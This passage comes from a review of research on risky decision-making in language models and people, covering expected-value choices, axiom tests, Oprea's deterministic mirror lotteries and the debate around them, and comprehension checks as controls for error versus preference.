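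Ge and colleagues suggest that this first stage, in which a model learns from example answers, separates the two kinds of model, because they saw no systematic effect of the later stages. Their figures for listed outcomes don't fully fit this explanation, since the 7B reasoning model's precision for gains rose from about 22 after the first stage to 1,000 after the second.

### Asking for an explanation

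The three instructions asked for the letter alone, the letter and one sentence of explanation, or the letter and a brief mathematical explanation. Most models came closest to maximising expected value when they gave one sentence, and asking for mathematics often made them worse again. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with no explanation. If the conversational models' problem were that they skip the arithmetic, the mathematical explanation should have helped most.

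Reasoning models varied too. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, the 7B version of Olmo 3 and the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the conversational pattern, and the larger reasoning versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 changed noticeably when asked for mathematics.

The wording of the instruction may explain the disappointing result. Ge and colleagues told models to respond with "A" or "B" plus an explanation, which encourages them to put the letter first. A model without hidden reasoning then has to choose before calculating, as in the advice scenarios of Zhang and colleagues. Ge and colleagues did not test whether explaining first changes the results, which they list as a limitation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that calculating does not help.

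### Lotteries shown as lists of outcomes

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, drawn at random from the same lotteries. To work out the expected value, a model now has to average a column of numbers for each option. Every commercial model chose the option with the higher expected value less often, and its answers moved closer to the human ones. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. Most of the open reasoning models also shifted a lot. People, by contrast, chose the higher expected value more often.

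Sampling chance could explain part of such a shift. In the first pair, the two lotteries differ by 0.36 in expected value, but the difference between their averages over 20 draws has a standard deviation of about 15. In almost half of such lists, the lottery with the lower expected value would have the higher average. A model that averaged the numbers perfectly would then seem to make mistakes if the benchmark used the underlying probabilities. But sampling chance would affect GPT-5.1 as much as GPT-4.1, and GPT-5.1 hardly shifted.

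Addition errors are a more natural explanation, but they don't easily account for the effect of list length. The commercial conversational models did better with lists of 100 payoffs than with lists of 20, even though the longer lists have five times as many numbers to add. This suggests that the models weren't adding the numbers at all and relied on a rough impression of the list, as people may have done too.

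### Axiom tests with thinking on and off

The open models in the paired comparison differ in training, so a cleaner experiment would turn reasoning on and off in the same model. Tak and colleagues tested how thinking affects compliance with each of the four axioms behind expected utility, using several families of models. Models that reasoned before answering complied more often than models that did not, across families and sizes. Tak and colleagues considered the failures without thinking so basic that they estimated utility functions only for models with thinking on.

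The four tests measure rather different things:

- For completeness, the researchers asked each question twice with the options swapped, for example $100 today or $105 tomorrow. An undecided answer or a different choice after the swap counted as a violation. A position bias is enough to fail this test.
- For transitivity, they asked about all three pairs within a set of three options and looked for cycles. If a model tossed a coin for each answer, 75% of its sets would pass, so a fairly high score means little.
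- For continuity, they offered a sure $20 or a chance p of $30 and otherwise $10, and raised p from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. A consistent chooser switches once. A coin-tossing model would almost never do so.
- For independence, they checked whether a choice stayed the same when they mixed both options with a common third one.

The continuity and independence prompts also told the model to maximise its monetary gain. This makes the continuity question an arithmetic problem with a correct answer, since the two options have the same expected payoff at p = 50%. A model that switches back and forth has made errors, but one that switches once may just be following the instruction, with no attitude to risk of its own.

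The published example of the independence test is even less demanding. Its base options are $30 or $20, and the mixed version offers a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The $20 option is dominated, so anyone with an ordinary utility function would pass, as would anyone who weights probabilities as people do. Failing such a question is therefore an error. Better scores with thinking turned on show that reasoning removes errors of this kind, but not that it removes the common ratio effect, which a question like this cannot elicit.

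The models' answers can also contradict their written reasoning. When Qwen3 8B was asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, it reasoned at length that an AI has no preferences and can't receive money, and concluded that it should respond "Indifferent". It then answered $30, which was sensible but didn't come from its written reasoning.

### Changing the stakes around the same questions

Lottery questions state the probabilities, so the model only has to weigh outcomes, but in practice a model often has to estimate the probabilities itself. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested this case by keeping a set of exam questions fixed and varying the scores for right and wrong answers. The questions, each with four options, came from medical licensing exams, a general knowledge test and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model could answer or refuse, and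 refusing always scored zero.

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is above 8/9, or about 89%. If a right answer earns 8 and a wrong one loses 1, the threshold is about 11%, so even a random guess is worthwhile. The tests covered six models from 2024, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

In the most telling case, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering was a dominated option whatever the model's confidence or attitude to risk. Yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time on GPQA. When a right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost nothing, some models still refused, although answering could only help.

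Wu and colleagues then removed the exam question and kept the scores, so the model chose between guessing blindly among four boxes and declining to guess. When nothing could be gained, the models now refused 93% to 99% of the time, so they could evidently use the scores without an exam question. With one, they mostly answered it, which looks more like a habit of answering questions than an arithmetic error or a liking for risk.

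Splitting the task into separate requests helped. The model first answered the question, then estimated in a new prompt the chance that its answer was right, and decided in a third prompt whether to submit it, given the scores for right and wrong answers. Explicit expected-value calculations became far more common. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, the average score on GPQA rose from −3.47 to −1.31. A single prompt that listed the same steps seldom helped.

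The improved score is still worse than the zero a model would get by refusing every question, and wrong probabilities are a likely reason. When the prompt didn't mention the scores, GPT-4o scored −3.34, which corresponds to about 52% right answers if it answered every question. A model that gets half its answers right but estimates its accuracy at 95% will correctly calculate 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 and submit, although its true expected score is −3.5. Consistent with this, a prompt change that improved the models' estimates of their own accuracy raised the final score in 10 of 12 cases.

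Refusing can also reflect a preference. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that was 95% confident and refused because the possible loss of 8 points outweighed the gain. They treat this as a failure to reason with expected values, but a person who feels losses two and a half times as strongly as gains would also refuse, even after calculating perfectly. The prompt asked for the highest possible score, so the model was probably wrong by the standard of the task, but the refusal alone doesn't show whether it miscalculated or was averse to losses.

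The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had the same trouble. On GPQA with the 8-point penalty, they scored −1.74 and −1.41 when told the scores, and −0.52 and −0.23 with separate requests. These results show that training in reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will weigh the stakes, though both models are from early 2025 and newer ones may do better.

### A network trained only on arithmetic

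The studies so far test whether calculation makes models less like people. Other work suggests that learning to calculate can itself produce human-like distortions. In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a very small language model, with about 10 million parameters, only on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50, with no ordinary text, lottery questions or human choices.

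In one version, the probabilities and amounts in the equations appeared as often as they do in everyday life, so probabilities near 0 and 1 and small sums of money were the most common. In another, all values were equally frequent. Two further versions had unreliable answers on the right-hand side of the equations.

The researchers then froze the network and gave it the expected-value calculation for each lottery in two large sets of human choices. Without asking it to choose, they fitted a regression that used its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent an input inside the network, to predict how often people had picked each lottery.

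| Predictor of human choices | Variance explained, 13,006 problems | Variance explained, 270 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic network, everyday frequencies | 70.8% | 65.5% |
| Arithmetic network, equal frequencies | 69.3% | 63.2% |
| Arithmetic network, everyday frequencies, unreliable answers | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| Untrained network | 21.0% | 28.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, embeddings of the question in words | 66.2% | 55.7% |
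| Llama 3 70B, its own choices | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Difference in expected value | 31.6% | 43.9% |

When Zhu and colleagues reduced the network's embedding of each probability to a single number, the result also followed the human weighting curve, with γ = 0.58, close to the 0.61 that Tversky and Kahneman found for people. The embeddings of amounts flattened as the amounts grew and were steeper for losses than for gains. These distortions were weaker in the versions trained on other equations and in Llama 3. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people's departures from rational choice may come mainly from errors in computing expected values.

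The experiment does support the narrower claim that human-like curves for probability and money can arise in a system with no preferences, simply because it learned arithmetic on numbers that occur with everyday frequencies. Finding such curves in a chatbot would therefore not show that it has human attitudes to risk.

But the predicted choices come from a regression that Zhu and colleagues fitted to human choices. It has hundreds of coefficients, because each embedding contains 320 numbers, while prospect theory has only a few. A formula this flexible can pick up many regularities in how people respond to numbers, including ones unrelated to mistakes in multiplication. The version trained on unreliable answers still beat prospect theory on the larger set, which suggests that much of the predictive power depends little on accurate arithmetic. The everyday frequencies improved the predictions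 by only about two percentage points.

The study also does not show that the network's errors match human errors, which would require comparing its wrong answers with people's choices. The gap between Llama 3's embeddings and its stated choices shows that information inside a model need not determine what it picks.

### Correcting errors or adopting a rule

Reasoning models come closer to maximising expected value, and the results so far fit two explanations equally well. Calculation may remove errors and reveal that the model's real attitude is neutral towards risk. Alternatively, once a model starts to calculate, it may treat the question as an exercise with a correct answer and follow a rule of computing both expected values and reporting the larger one. In that case, the rule would have replaced any attitude the model showed when answering directly, rather than corrected it.

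Tak and colleagues' lottery results leave little doubt that a reasoning model can choose by expected value. They offered Qwen3 4B either a sure sum of $10 to $100 or a gamble whose expected value was within 15% of that sum, and didn't tell it what to aim for. With thinking on, the model switched to the gamble almost exactly where its expected value passed the sure sum. Even a slightly risk-averse chooser, with utility x^0.9, would have turned down some gambles that the model took. Such a chooser would accept a gamble with a 30% chance of winning only if its expected value were about 14% higher than the sure sum.

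The model also stopped following the rule easily. When the prompt told it to act as a person feeling fear, it almost never gambled, and under anger it gambled even when the expected value was lower. In one case, a frightened persona had to choose between an action that saved one life and another that would save either three or five. Qwen3 4B correctly calculated that the second saved 3.5 lives on average, but chose the first, reasoning that fear makes people want certainty. This choice was an error because the second action always saves at least three lives and so dominates the first.

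To tell the two accounts apart, an experimenter needs questions on which they predict different answers.

| Observation | If calculation only corrects errors | If calculation brings in an expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries whose expected values the model already states correctly without reasoning | Choices stay as they were | Choices move to the higher expected value |
| A sure $50 or a 50% chance of $100 | The same lean as before, in both orders | No stable preference, or a choice that follows position |
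| A sure $4 million or a 50% chance of $10 million | A risk-averse model takes the sure sum | The model gambles |

The comparison in the first row is the most useful because it uses the model as its own control. Suppose a model that answers directly takes a sure $70 over an 80% chance of $100, and also states correctly, without reasoning, that the gamble's expected value is $80. If it takes the gamble when allowed to reason, an arithmetic error probably doesn't explain its earlier choice. The model could still have skipped the calculation when choosing, and supplying the finished calculation is a way to rule this out.

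Bets with equal expected value are a useful test because the expected-value rule doesn't favor either one. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3 4B a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown chance, matched in expected value. With thinking on, it strongly preferred the known chance. That preference concerns missing information rather than risk, but it shows that calculation needn't erase every attitude. It may override only those that conflict with the calculated result.

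The written reasoning can also help show whether a choice reflects a preference. If a model computes $80 and $70, says it would rather be certain, and takes the $70 consistently across wordings, its preference for certainty remains after the calculation. If it only computes the two values before answering, it is probably applying the expected-value rule. But Qwen3 8B concluded "Indifferent" in its reasoning and then picked the $30, so written reasoning is useful evidence only when a model's answers follow it over many questions.

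## Removing the risk: tests with deterministic payoffs

People and models can misread a percentage, multiply badly or answer carelessly in any choice, but their attitudes to risk can only affect risky ones. An experimenter can therefore remove the risk from a lottery, keep its numbers and layout, and see whether the odd valuations remain. The riskless version is called a deterministic mirror. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked people to value lotteries and their mirrors and found much the same departures from expected value in both. Other economists dispute what that result means, and their objections also apply to tests of language models.

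### Lotteries and mirrors made of boxes

Each question described 100 boxes, some holding $25 and the rest empty. The lottery paid the contents of one box opened at random, and the mirror paid the total contents of all 100 boxes divided by 100. With $25 in 10 of the boxes, the lottery is a 10% chance of $25 and the mirror pays $2.50 for certain.

Oprea filled 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 boxes with gains in one set of questions and with losses in another, and added two questions that mixed gains with losses. Every subject valued all 12 lotteries and all 12 mirrors. In most questions, the subject compared the boxes with a list of sure amounts that rose by $1 a row, and the row where the subject switched from one to the other gave the value.

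Someone who values the 10-box mirror at $5 has certainly made a mistake, because they would turn down a sure $4 to receive $2.50. Valuing a mirror at anything other than its expected value leads to dominated choices of this sort. Someone who values the 10-box lottery at $5 may also have made a mistake, or may simply like long shots.

Mirrors can also distinguish the risk-neutral agent who misreads every probability as closer to 50% from the agent who reads probabilities correctly but weights them by the same formula. No set of lottery questions could tell these two apart. The table gives their values for two of Oprea's questions, along with those of the square-root chooser.

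| Chooser | 10 boxes, lottery | 10 boxes, mirror | 90 boxes, lottery | 90 boxes, mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads probabilities, risk neutral | $5.28 | $5.28 | $19.72 | $19.72 |
| Reads correctly, weights probabilities | $5.28 | $2.50 | $19.72 | $22.50 |
| Reads correctly, square-root utility | $0.25 | $2.50 | $20.25 | $22.50 |

The misreader treats 10 filled boxes as 21, and makes the same mistake when the payoff is the average of the boxes. The other two have attitudes that only matter under risk, so they value these deterministic mirrors correctly.

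### What people did

Oprea recruited 184 subjects online in 2023 for the main experiment. Their average valuations showed the fourfold pattern in both the lotteries and the mirrors. Over the eight questions that measure the pattern, departures from expected value were on average 97% as large in the mirrors as in the lotteries. The median subject gave the same value to a lottery and its mirror in every question. In the two mixed questions, subjects gave losses extra weight in both versions, but the effect was about 80% as strong in the mirrors.

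Oprea also found a correlation of 0.62 between subjects' departures in lotteries and their departures in mirrors, counted in the direction that prospect theory predicts. Only 14% of subjects showed the predicted departures in lotteries but not in mirrors, which is what a pure attitude to risk would produce. Another 59% showed them at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries, and 22% showed them in both but more strongly in lotteries.

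Difficult multiplication doesn't seem to be the cause. When Oprea cut the 100 boxes to four, so that a 75% chance became three boxes out of four, the results hardly changed. He suggests that people avoid the effort of setting the problem up properly and settle for a rough impression. The pattern was stronger in subjects who answered quickly, gave different answers to repeated questions or did badly on a short reasoning test. Among university students playing for five times the money, the pattern was weaker overall, and it was 82% as strong in the mirror version as in the lottery version.

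The risk mattered little compared with how subjects were asked for their valuations. Having them state a value directly, instead of working down a list, moved valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, and it affected lotteries and mirrors in nearly the same way.

Oprea claims that lottery valuations are an unreliable way to measure people's attitudes to risk, because mistakes alone can produce the fourfold pattern and people who make such mistakes in mirrors tend to show the same departures in lotteries. He doesn't conclude that people lack attitudes to risk.

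### Did the subjects understand the mirrors?

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu objected in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* (2025) that many subjects had not understood the task. Before the valuations, Oprea had given each subject four practice questions on lotteries and four on mirrors. Given 50 boxes with $16 and 50 empty boxes, subjects had to state the chance of being paid $16, $8, $4 or nothing. The chance of $16 is 50% in the lottery but zero in the mirror, which always pays $8, so a subject who answers 50% for the mirror has mistaken it for a lottery.

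Three-quarters of the subjects got at least one of these questions wrong, and they made more errors on the mirrors. Among the quarter who made no errors, the median subject valued mirrors at expected value and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Banki and colleagues conclude that subjects who understood the task treated risk and certainty quite differently.

They also found signs of careless answering, which Simonsohn described on the research methods blog Data Colada. In Oprea's data, 21% of subjects broke the simplest rule of valuation, for example by valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among subjects who made no practice errors, 12.4% broke the rule. Careless answers pull averages towards the middle of the scale, which raises the average value given to unlikely gains and lowers that given to likely ones. Wu (2025),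 in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, argues more fully that such noise produces both the fourfold pattern and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors, since a person who is careless with one is usually careless with the other.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replies that looking at medians conceals the errors. Among subjects with perfect practice scores, average mirror values still departed from expected value in the predicted direction in every question, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors was about as strong as before. Roughly three-quarters of all departures were in that direction, for both lotteries and mirrors.

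He also argues that the practice questions corrected misunderstandings more than they measured them. Subjects had to find the right answer before moving on, and their error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half over the course of practice. Fewer than half of the mirror errors were consistent with mistaking the mirror for a lottery, and only 10% of subjects made that kind of error every time they could. Practice errors also predicted the pattern about equally in mirrors and lotteries. If they mainly identified people who confused the two tasks, they should have predicted it only in mirrors, so Oprea takes them as a sign of low effort.

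Simonsohn (2025) replies in *"Complexity" 2* that the medians are stable and representative. When he redrew the sample 150 times, most of the mirror medians were identical every time. The average is unrepresentative, since only about 3% of people gave the 10-box mirror a value close to it.

The averages and medians are compatible because most of the careful subjects valued mirrors correctly, while a minority made errors that mostly ran one way. That one-sidedness is weaker evidence for a systematic mistake than Oprea suggests, because random errors on this scale would also mostly run one way. If a subject picked amounts at random between $0 and $25, 90% of them would be too high for the mirror with 10 full boxes and 75% would be too high for the one with 25. With 90 or 75 full boxes, the same shares would be too low. Over those questions, about 82% of random errors would run in the direction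 prospect theory predicts, more than the three-quarters that Oprea observed.

However, random errors would distort lottery valuations in the same way, so this explanation still supports Oprea's view that part of the fourfold pattern is error. It counts against the stronger view that the whole pattern is error, which Oprea also rejects as a reading of his paper. In his *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, he says he never proposed to replace prospect theory with "complexity", because prospect theory describes choices without specifying whether they reflect tastes or mistakes.

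Follow-up experiments suggest that the instructions matter a great deal. When Li, Liu, Niu and Wang repeated the comparison in 2025 and explained the task aloud, average lottery values followed prospect theory and average mirror values matched expected value. The gap was smaller without the spoken explanation. George Wu used simple choices between two options, where random answers push results towards an even split and can't create the fourfold pattern. With lotteries, his subjects took more risk on unlikely gains than on likely ones, and they made no such distinction with mirrors. However, Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries. The evidence on people is mixed, but they seem to treat lotteries and mirrors more differently the better they understand the payment rule.

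### Reading the four possible results

An experimenter who gives a language model a lottery and its mirror can get one of four results.

| Lottery value differs from EV | Mirror value differs from EV | Simplest explanation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An error common to both tasks, such as misreading or bad arithmetic | The model took the mirror for a lottery, or each departure has its own cause |
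| Yes | No | An attitude to risk | The model calculated only in the mirror, or found the lottery harder to work out |
| No | Yes | The model misunderstood the mirror's payment rule | An error and an attitude to risk cancelled out in the lottery |
| No | No | Risk neutrality and no errors | The model applies an expected-value rule to anything that looks like a lottery |

Lottery and mirror values can be wrong by the same amount for different reasons. Suppose a chooser has a real taste for overweighting small chances, and values the 10-box lottery at $5 and the 90-box lottery at $20. In the mirrors, the same chooser gives the right answer ($2.50 or $22.50) three times in four and otherwise names a random amount between $0 and $25. The average mirror values are 0.75 × 2.50 + 0.25 × 12.50 = $5 and 0.75 × 22.50 + 0.25 × 12.50 = $20. These equal the lottery values, although carelessness caused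 only the mirror errors.

An experimenter can test whether the cause is shared by changing something that should affect only one of the suspected causes. If answers could run up to $50 instead of $25, the random ones would average $25, and the value of the 10-box mirror would rise from $5 to about $8.13. The lottery value would stay at $5, so the two would no longer match. A correlation across many people, like the one Oprea reports, is better evidence than matching averages, but carelessness can also produce one.

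A model that gets the lottery "wrong" and the mirror right is the best candidate for having a real attitude to risk, because it has shown that it can read and combine the numbers. But the lottery may still involve errors that the mirror doesn't. Oprea cites an experiment by Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa, published in 2019, in which people bid on an object of uncertain value. Overbidding was 20 percentage points less common when the object paid its expected value for certain, which suggests that uncertainty makes a problem harder to think through. Oprea therefore treats the errors in mirrors as a minimum estimate of the errors in lotteries.

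For example, suppose a model values the 90-box lottery at $19 and its mirror at $21. The lottery valuation is $3.50 below the expected value of $22.50. The mirror valuation is $1.50 below it, and since the mirror has no risk, that part of the gap is error. The other $2 could be risk aversion, but it could also include mistakes the model makes only when there is risk.

Language models raise a further problem, because the mirror's wording can prompt a calculation. "You receive the average of all the boxes" comes closer to telling the model to compute an average than "one box will be opened at random" does. A model might do the arithmetic for the mirror but not for the lottery, and the gap between its answers would then come from the skipped arithmetic rather than from an attitude to risk. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model's written working in both tasks, or by giving it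 the finished calculation in both. Oprea expects that stating the expected value would remove more of the pattern from mirrors than from lotteries, since a mirror is worth its expected value, while someone valuing a lottery still has to decide how much the risk matters.

It is rarer for a model to value the lottery correctly and the mirror incorrectly. Its training may have included thousands of lottery questions but few mirrors, so it could add up the boxes and fail to divide, or answer with the $25 prize. Two errors can also cancel in the lottery but not in the mirror. A chooser who reads 10 filled boxes as 21 and has utility x^0.68 values the 10-box lottery at $2.54, almost exactly its expected value of $2.50, but values the mirror at $5.28. Testing several probabilities would reveal the problem, because with 90 boxes the errors no longer cancel and the chooser values the lottery at $17.64,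 far below its expected value of $22.50.

When both values are correct, the result rules out large errors of reading and arithmetic for those questions. It can't show that the model distinguished between the payment rules, because a model that ignored them and always reported the expected value would give the same answers.

### The same test on language models

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, ran Oprea's comparison on five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and a DeepSeek model. The boxes held gains or losses of $50, and the chance of a full box ran from 5% to 95% in steps of five points. The models had to name the sure amount worth as much as the boxes.

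Horton and colleagues also tested every model with four prompts. In three of them, they told the model "you are very bad at math", that it was average at math, or that it was a mathematical genius. The fourth, a baseline, didn't describe the model's math ability. Combining the four prompts with two payment rules, gains and losses, 19 probabilities, five models and 10 repetitions gave 15,200 answers.

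Lottery and mirror valuations generally moved together. Every combination of model and prompt that produced the fourfold pattern in lotteries also produced it in mirrors, and where lottery values matched the expected value, so did mirror values. Valuations from the weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Haiku 3, were far from the expected value. The three stronger models mostly gave the expected value with the baseline prompt and with prompts that cast them as average or brilliant at mathematics. They showed the fourfold pattern most clearly when the prompt cast them as very bad at mathematics.

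Horton and colleagues see this as suggestive support for Oprea's view of people. They propose that the models learned from human writing how people simplify hard problems, and reproduce those habits when the prompt describes someone who finds mathematics hard. They think it unlikely that the models recalled prospect theory, because the departures varied with the stated ability and the researchers found no published account of such a link that the models could have copied. They also reject random noise as an explanation, because noise should have produced at least one line that sloped the opposite way, and none did.

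The argument about noise fails for the same reason as in the human data. With a $50 prize, a careless chooser who is right four times in five and otherwise answers at random values a 5% chance at $7 on average, $4.50 too high, and a 95% chance at $43, $4.50 too low. The average error falls linearly as the probability rises for gains and rises linearly for losses. The two lines cross at 50% and form the X shape that Horton and colleagues describe. Random answers of this kind always produce slopes in these directions, however many models the experiment includes.

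The same arithmetic suggests a simpler explanation for the poor mathematician's answers. A model playing someone who is bad at mathematics has to give some wrong answers. At a 5% chance, there is far more room for error above the correct value of $2.50 than below it, and at 95% there is far more room below the correct value. Wrong answers scattered over the available range would therefore resemble prospect theory on average, even if the model had learned nothing about how people respond to complexity. The individual answers would help to distinguish these explanations. Seven or eight correct answers out of ten, with the rest scattered, would point to occasional random error, while ten answers close to $7 would point to systematic overvaluation.

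### What the experiment says about models

Horton and colleagues study models to learn about people, and they state that studying models for their own sake is a different project. Their design reflects this, since they have the model act a part by calling it very bad at mathematics in the prompt. The model can still multiply, as its correct answers under the other prompts confirm, and the size of its errors depends on how it plays the part. Its answers under this prompt are therefore neither competence errors nor preferences of its own. Similarly, Tak and colleagues found that a prompt describing a frightened person made Qwen3 4B refuse almost every gamble.

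The baseline prompt gives the best evidence about the models themselves. With it, the three stronger models mostly valued both lotteries and mirrors at expected value (last row of the table). So they could read the probabilities and multiply, and they showed little risk aversion or risk seeking when asked for a sure equivalent. The result is weaker evidence that they understood the mirror, because a model could value every set of boxes at its expected value without taking into account how the boxes paid.

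For the two weaker models, both valuations were off, and the simplest explanation is an error common to the two tasks. They may still have misread the payment rule. In training text, the words "boxes" and "chance" appear far more often in lottery questions than in questions about averages, so a weak model may have treated the mirror as a lottery. Horton and colleagues argue against such confusion, but their evidence comes from how the stronger models behaved under different prompts and doesn't show how GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude Haiku 3 understood the rule. Asking the models separately what the mirror pays would have helped to test this.

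OpenAI and Anthropic released four of the five models in 2024 or earlier. Both companies have since replaced those models several times, and their newer models often reason at length before answering, so we can't infer from these results how GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 would value a mirror. Reasoning models tend to choose by expected value in ordinary lotteries, so they would probably value mirrors correctly too. Testing them with mirrors would then add little, because there would be no departure from expected value to explain.

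### Mirror tests for current models

A mirror would be most useful for a model that departs from expected value without being told to play a role, such as GPT-4.1. In the experiment of Mikaelson and colleagues, its certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of 20 units was 7.57, well below the expected value of 10. The mirror of that lottery would describe 100 boxes, 50 of them holding 20 units, and pay their average. If GPT-4.1 took a sure 8 over the mirror, it would be giving up 2 units with no risk to avoid, and the same error could explain its apparent dislike of risk. If it valued the mirror at 10 and the lottery at 7.57, a reading or multiplication error common to both tasks would be an unlikely explanation. Random answers wouldn't explain 7.57 either, because the sure amounts ran from 5 to 15 and random choices would pull the estimate towards 10.

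The human dispute suggests asking models for choices instead of values, which keeps random answers from imitating the fourfold pattern and makes mistakes easy to see in mirrors. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 pays $2.50 for certain, so a model that takes a sure $2 instead has made an error. In the lottery version, taking the sure $2 is compatible with risk aversion.

The amounts shouldn't all favour the boxes. If the sure sum were always worse than the mirror, a model that chose the boxes out of habit would look competent. Half the questions could offer a sure $2 and half a sure $3 against the same $2.50 mirror, with the order of the options swapped in each. Asking the same questions as lotteries would show how much the model's choices change when risk is added back.

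A person who has valued 12 lotteries may value the mirrors the same way out of habit, so Oprea had to randomise which set came first and check whether the order mattered. A language model that answers each question in a fresh session avoids this problem because it has no memory of the previous questions. The experimenter can also ask the same model about a lottery and its mirror thousands of times, with prompts that differ only in the sentence about how the boxes pay.

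## Comprehension checks, supplied calculations and chances to revise

A mirror removes the risk from a lottery, while other controls keep the risk and change what the experimenter asks or tells the chooser. An experimenter can ask the chooser to state the probabilities, add the finished calculation to the prompt, offer an option that nobody should want, or point out that two answers conflict and invite a change. All of these can mislead, either by making a preference look like an error or by making an error look like a preference.

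### Questions about the numbers

In a comprehension check, the chooser states each option's probabilities, payoffs or expected value. The experimenter then analyses only the lotteries the chooser described correctly. If misunderstanding causes the violations of expected utility, they should be rare in these lotteries and common in the ones the chooser got wrong.

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested this control and two rivals on people, collecting more than 74,000 decisions from over 4,000 subjects across seven experiments. They call a choice improvable if an adviser with the same information, full knowledge of what the chooser wants and a perfect ability to optimise would choose differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut that saves effort may be worth taking even if it leads to a worse choice.

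In the main experiment, 999 people recruited online each made 20 choices. A typical question offered a sure $14 or a 50% chance of $30. The chance of winning ranged from 10% to 90%, and the sure amount was always $1 above or $1 below the lottery's expected value, so a risk-neutral person would take the safe option half the time. Another set of questions divided both probabilities by five, which made the example a 20% chance of $14 or a 10% chance of $30. For every question, subjects filled in a table with the chance of drawing each colour of ticket and the payment for that colour. Two-thirds did so just before each choice, and the rest after making all their choices.

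Subjects who filled in the tables first got 11% of the lottery tables wrong. They took the sure amount 74% of the time, and they took the safer option 15 percentage points less often when the probabilities were divided by five, which is the common ratio effect. After a correct table, subjects took the sure amount 75% of the time and the common ratio effect was 15 points, compared with 67% and 8 points after an incorrect one. Misunderstanding the tickets therefore seems to have hidden these patterns more than it caused them.

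To find out how many errors the check misses, Bernheim and colleagues used riskless versions of the same tasks, which have a right answer. Every ticket in an option paid the same amount, which subjects had to calculate from a formula. Subjects chose the larger payment 97% of the time after a correct table and 65% after an incorrect one, so the check was informative. But about a quarter of all the wrong choices followed a correct table, meaning the subject had written down both payments correctly and then taken the smaller one. When only one option needed a calculation, these subjects avoided that option 68% of the time, which suggests that some of them didn't trust their own arithmetic. A lottery leaves more room for error than a comparison of two fixed payments, so the check probably misses a larger share of errors in lotteries.

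Comprehension checks also can't detect choice noise, which can produce a common ratio effect by itself. If one person's choices contained a fixed amount of additive noise and they took the safe option 74% of the time, they would take it about 55% of the time in the scaled-down question. The subjects took it about 59% of the time. This rough calculation ignores differences between people, but it means the 15-point effect is weak evidence against expected utility, however well the subjects understood the tickets. Bernheim and colleagues set this issue aside and study the effect only as a pattern of choices.

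The timing of the check also matters. Subjects who filled in the tables before choosing made errors in 11% of the riskless choices, against 24% for those who filled them in afterwards, so the table reduced the errors it was meant to measure. It hardly affected the lottery choices, where subjects took the sure amount 74% of the time with the table first and 76% without it.

With a language model, an experimenter can avoid this side effect by asking the comprehension question in a separate session, but a model that passes there may still make a random error when it chooses. If it gets a multiplication wrong in a random 20% of sessions, it passes a single check 80% of the time and still gets the multiplication wrong in 20% of the sessions where it chooses, whether or not it passed. Filtering on a single check removes only the errors that the model makes consistently on a particular question.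 Asking each comprehension question ten times and keeping only the lotteries with ten correct answers works better, because a model with a 20% error rate would pass only about 11% of the time.

Filtering also changes which questions remain. A weak model is more likely to be right about a 50% chance of $100 than about a 37% chance of $64, and few choosers may violate expected utility on the remaining questions. Studies should therefore report the unfiltered results for the remaining and discarded questions side by side.

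In STEER, Raman and colleagues went further in separating skills from decisions. They wrote separate multiple-choice questions for "compute expectations" and "maximize expected utility", and for arithmetic, the complement rule and finding the largest number in a set. They tested 14 models, from Llama 7B to GPT-4 Turbo. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters didn't reliably beat guessing, so their choices between lotteries are weak evidence about their risk attitudes.

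STEER includes a measure of whether a model's advanced skills rest on the basic ones. For a given skill, it takes each prerequisite on which the model does worse and adds up the gaps, after allowing for guessing. A large total means that the model chooses well but fails at the arithmetic the choice should require, so its success may depend on the wording. The opposite gap is more interesting for preferences, because a model that computes expectations well but often picks the "wrong" lottery may have an attitude to risk. Raman and colleagues count the risk-neutral choice as correct for simplicity, so someone who takes a sure $70 over an 80% chance of $100 because of square-root utility would lose marks. Total scores can't establish that a model has such an attitude, because the expectation questions and the choice questions use different numbers.

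### Confidence and matching patterns

Since checks of understanding miss some errors, economists have looked for broader signs of error, such as the chooser's own doubt. Bernheim and colleagues asked subjects after each choice how confident they were, from 0 to 100. If low confidence indicates error, risk aversion that comes from error should decrease as confidence rises.

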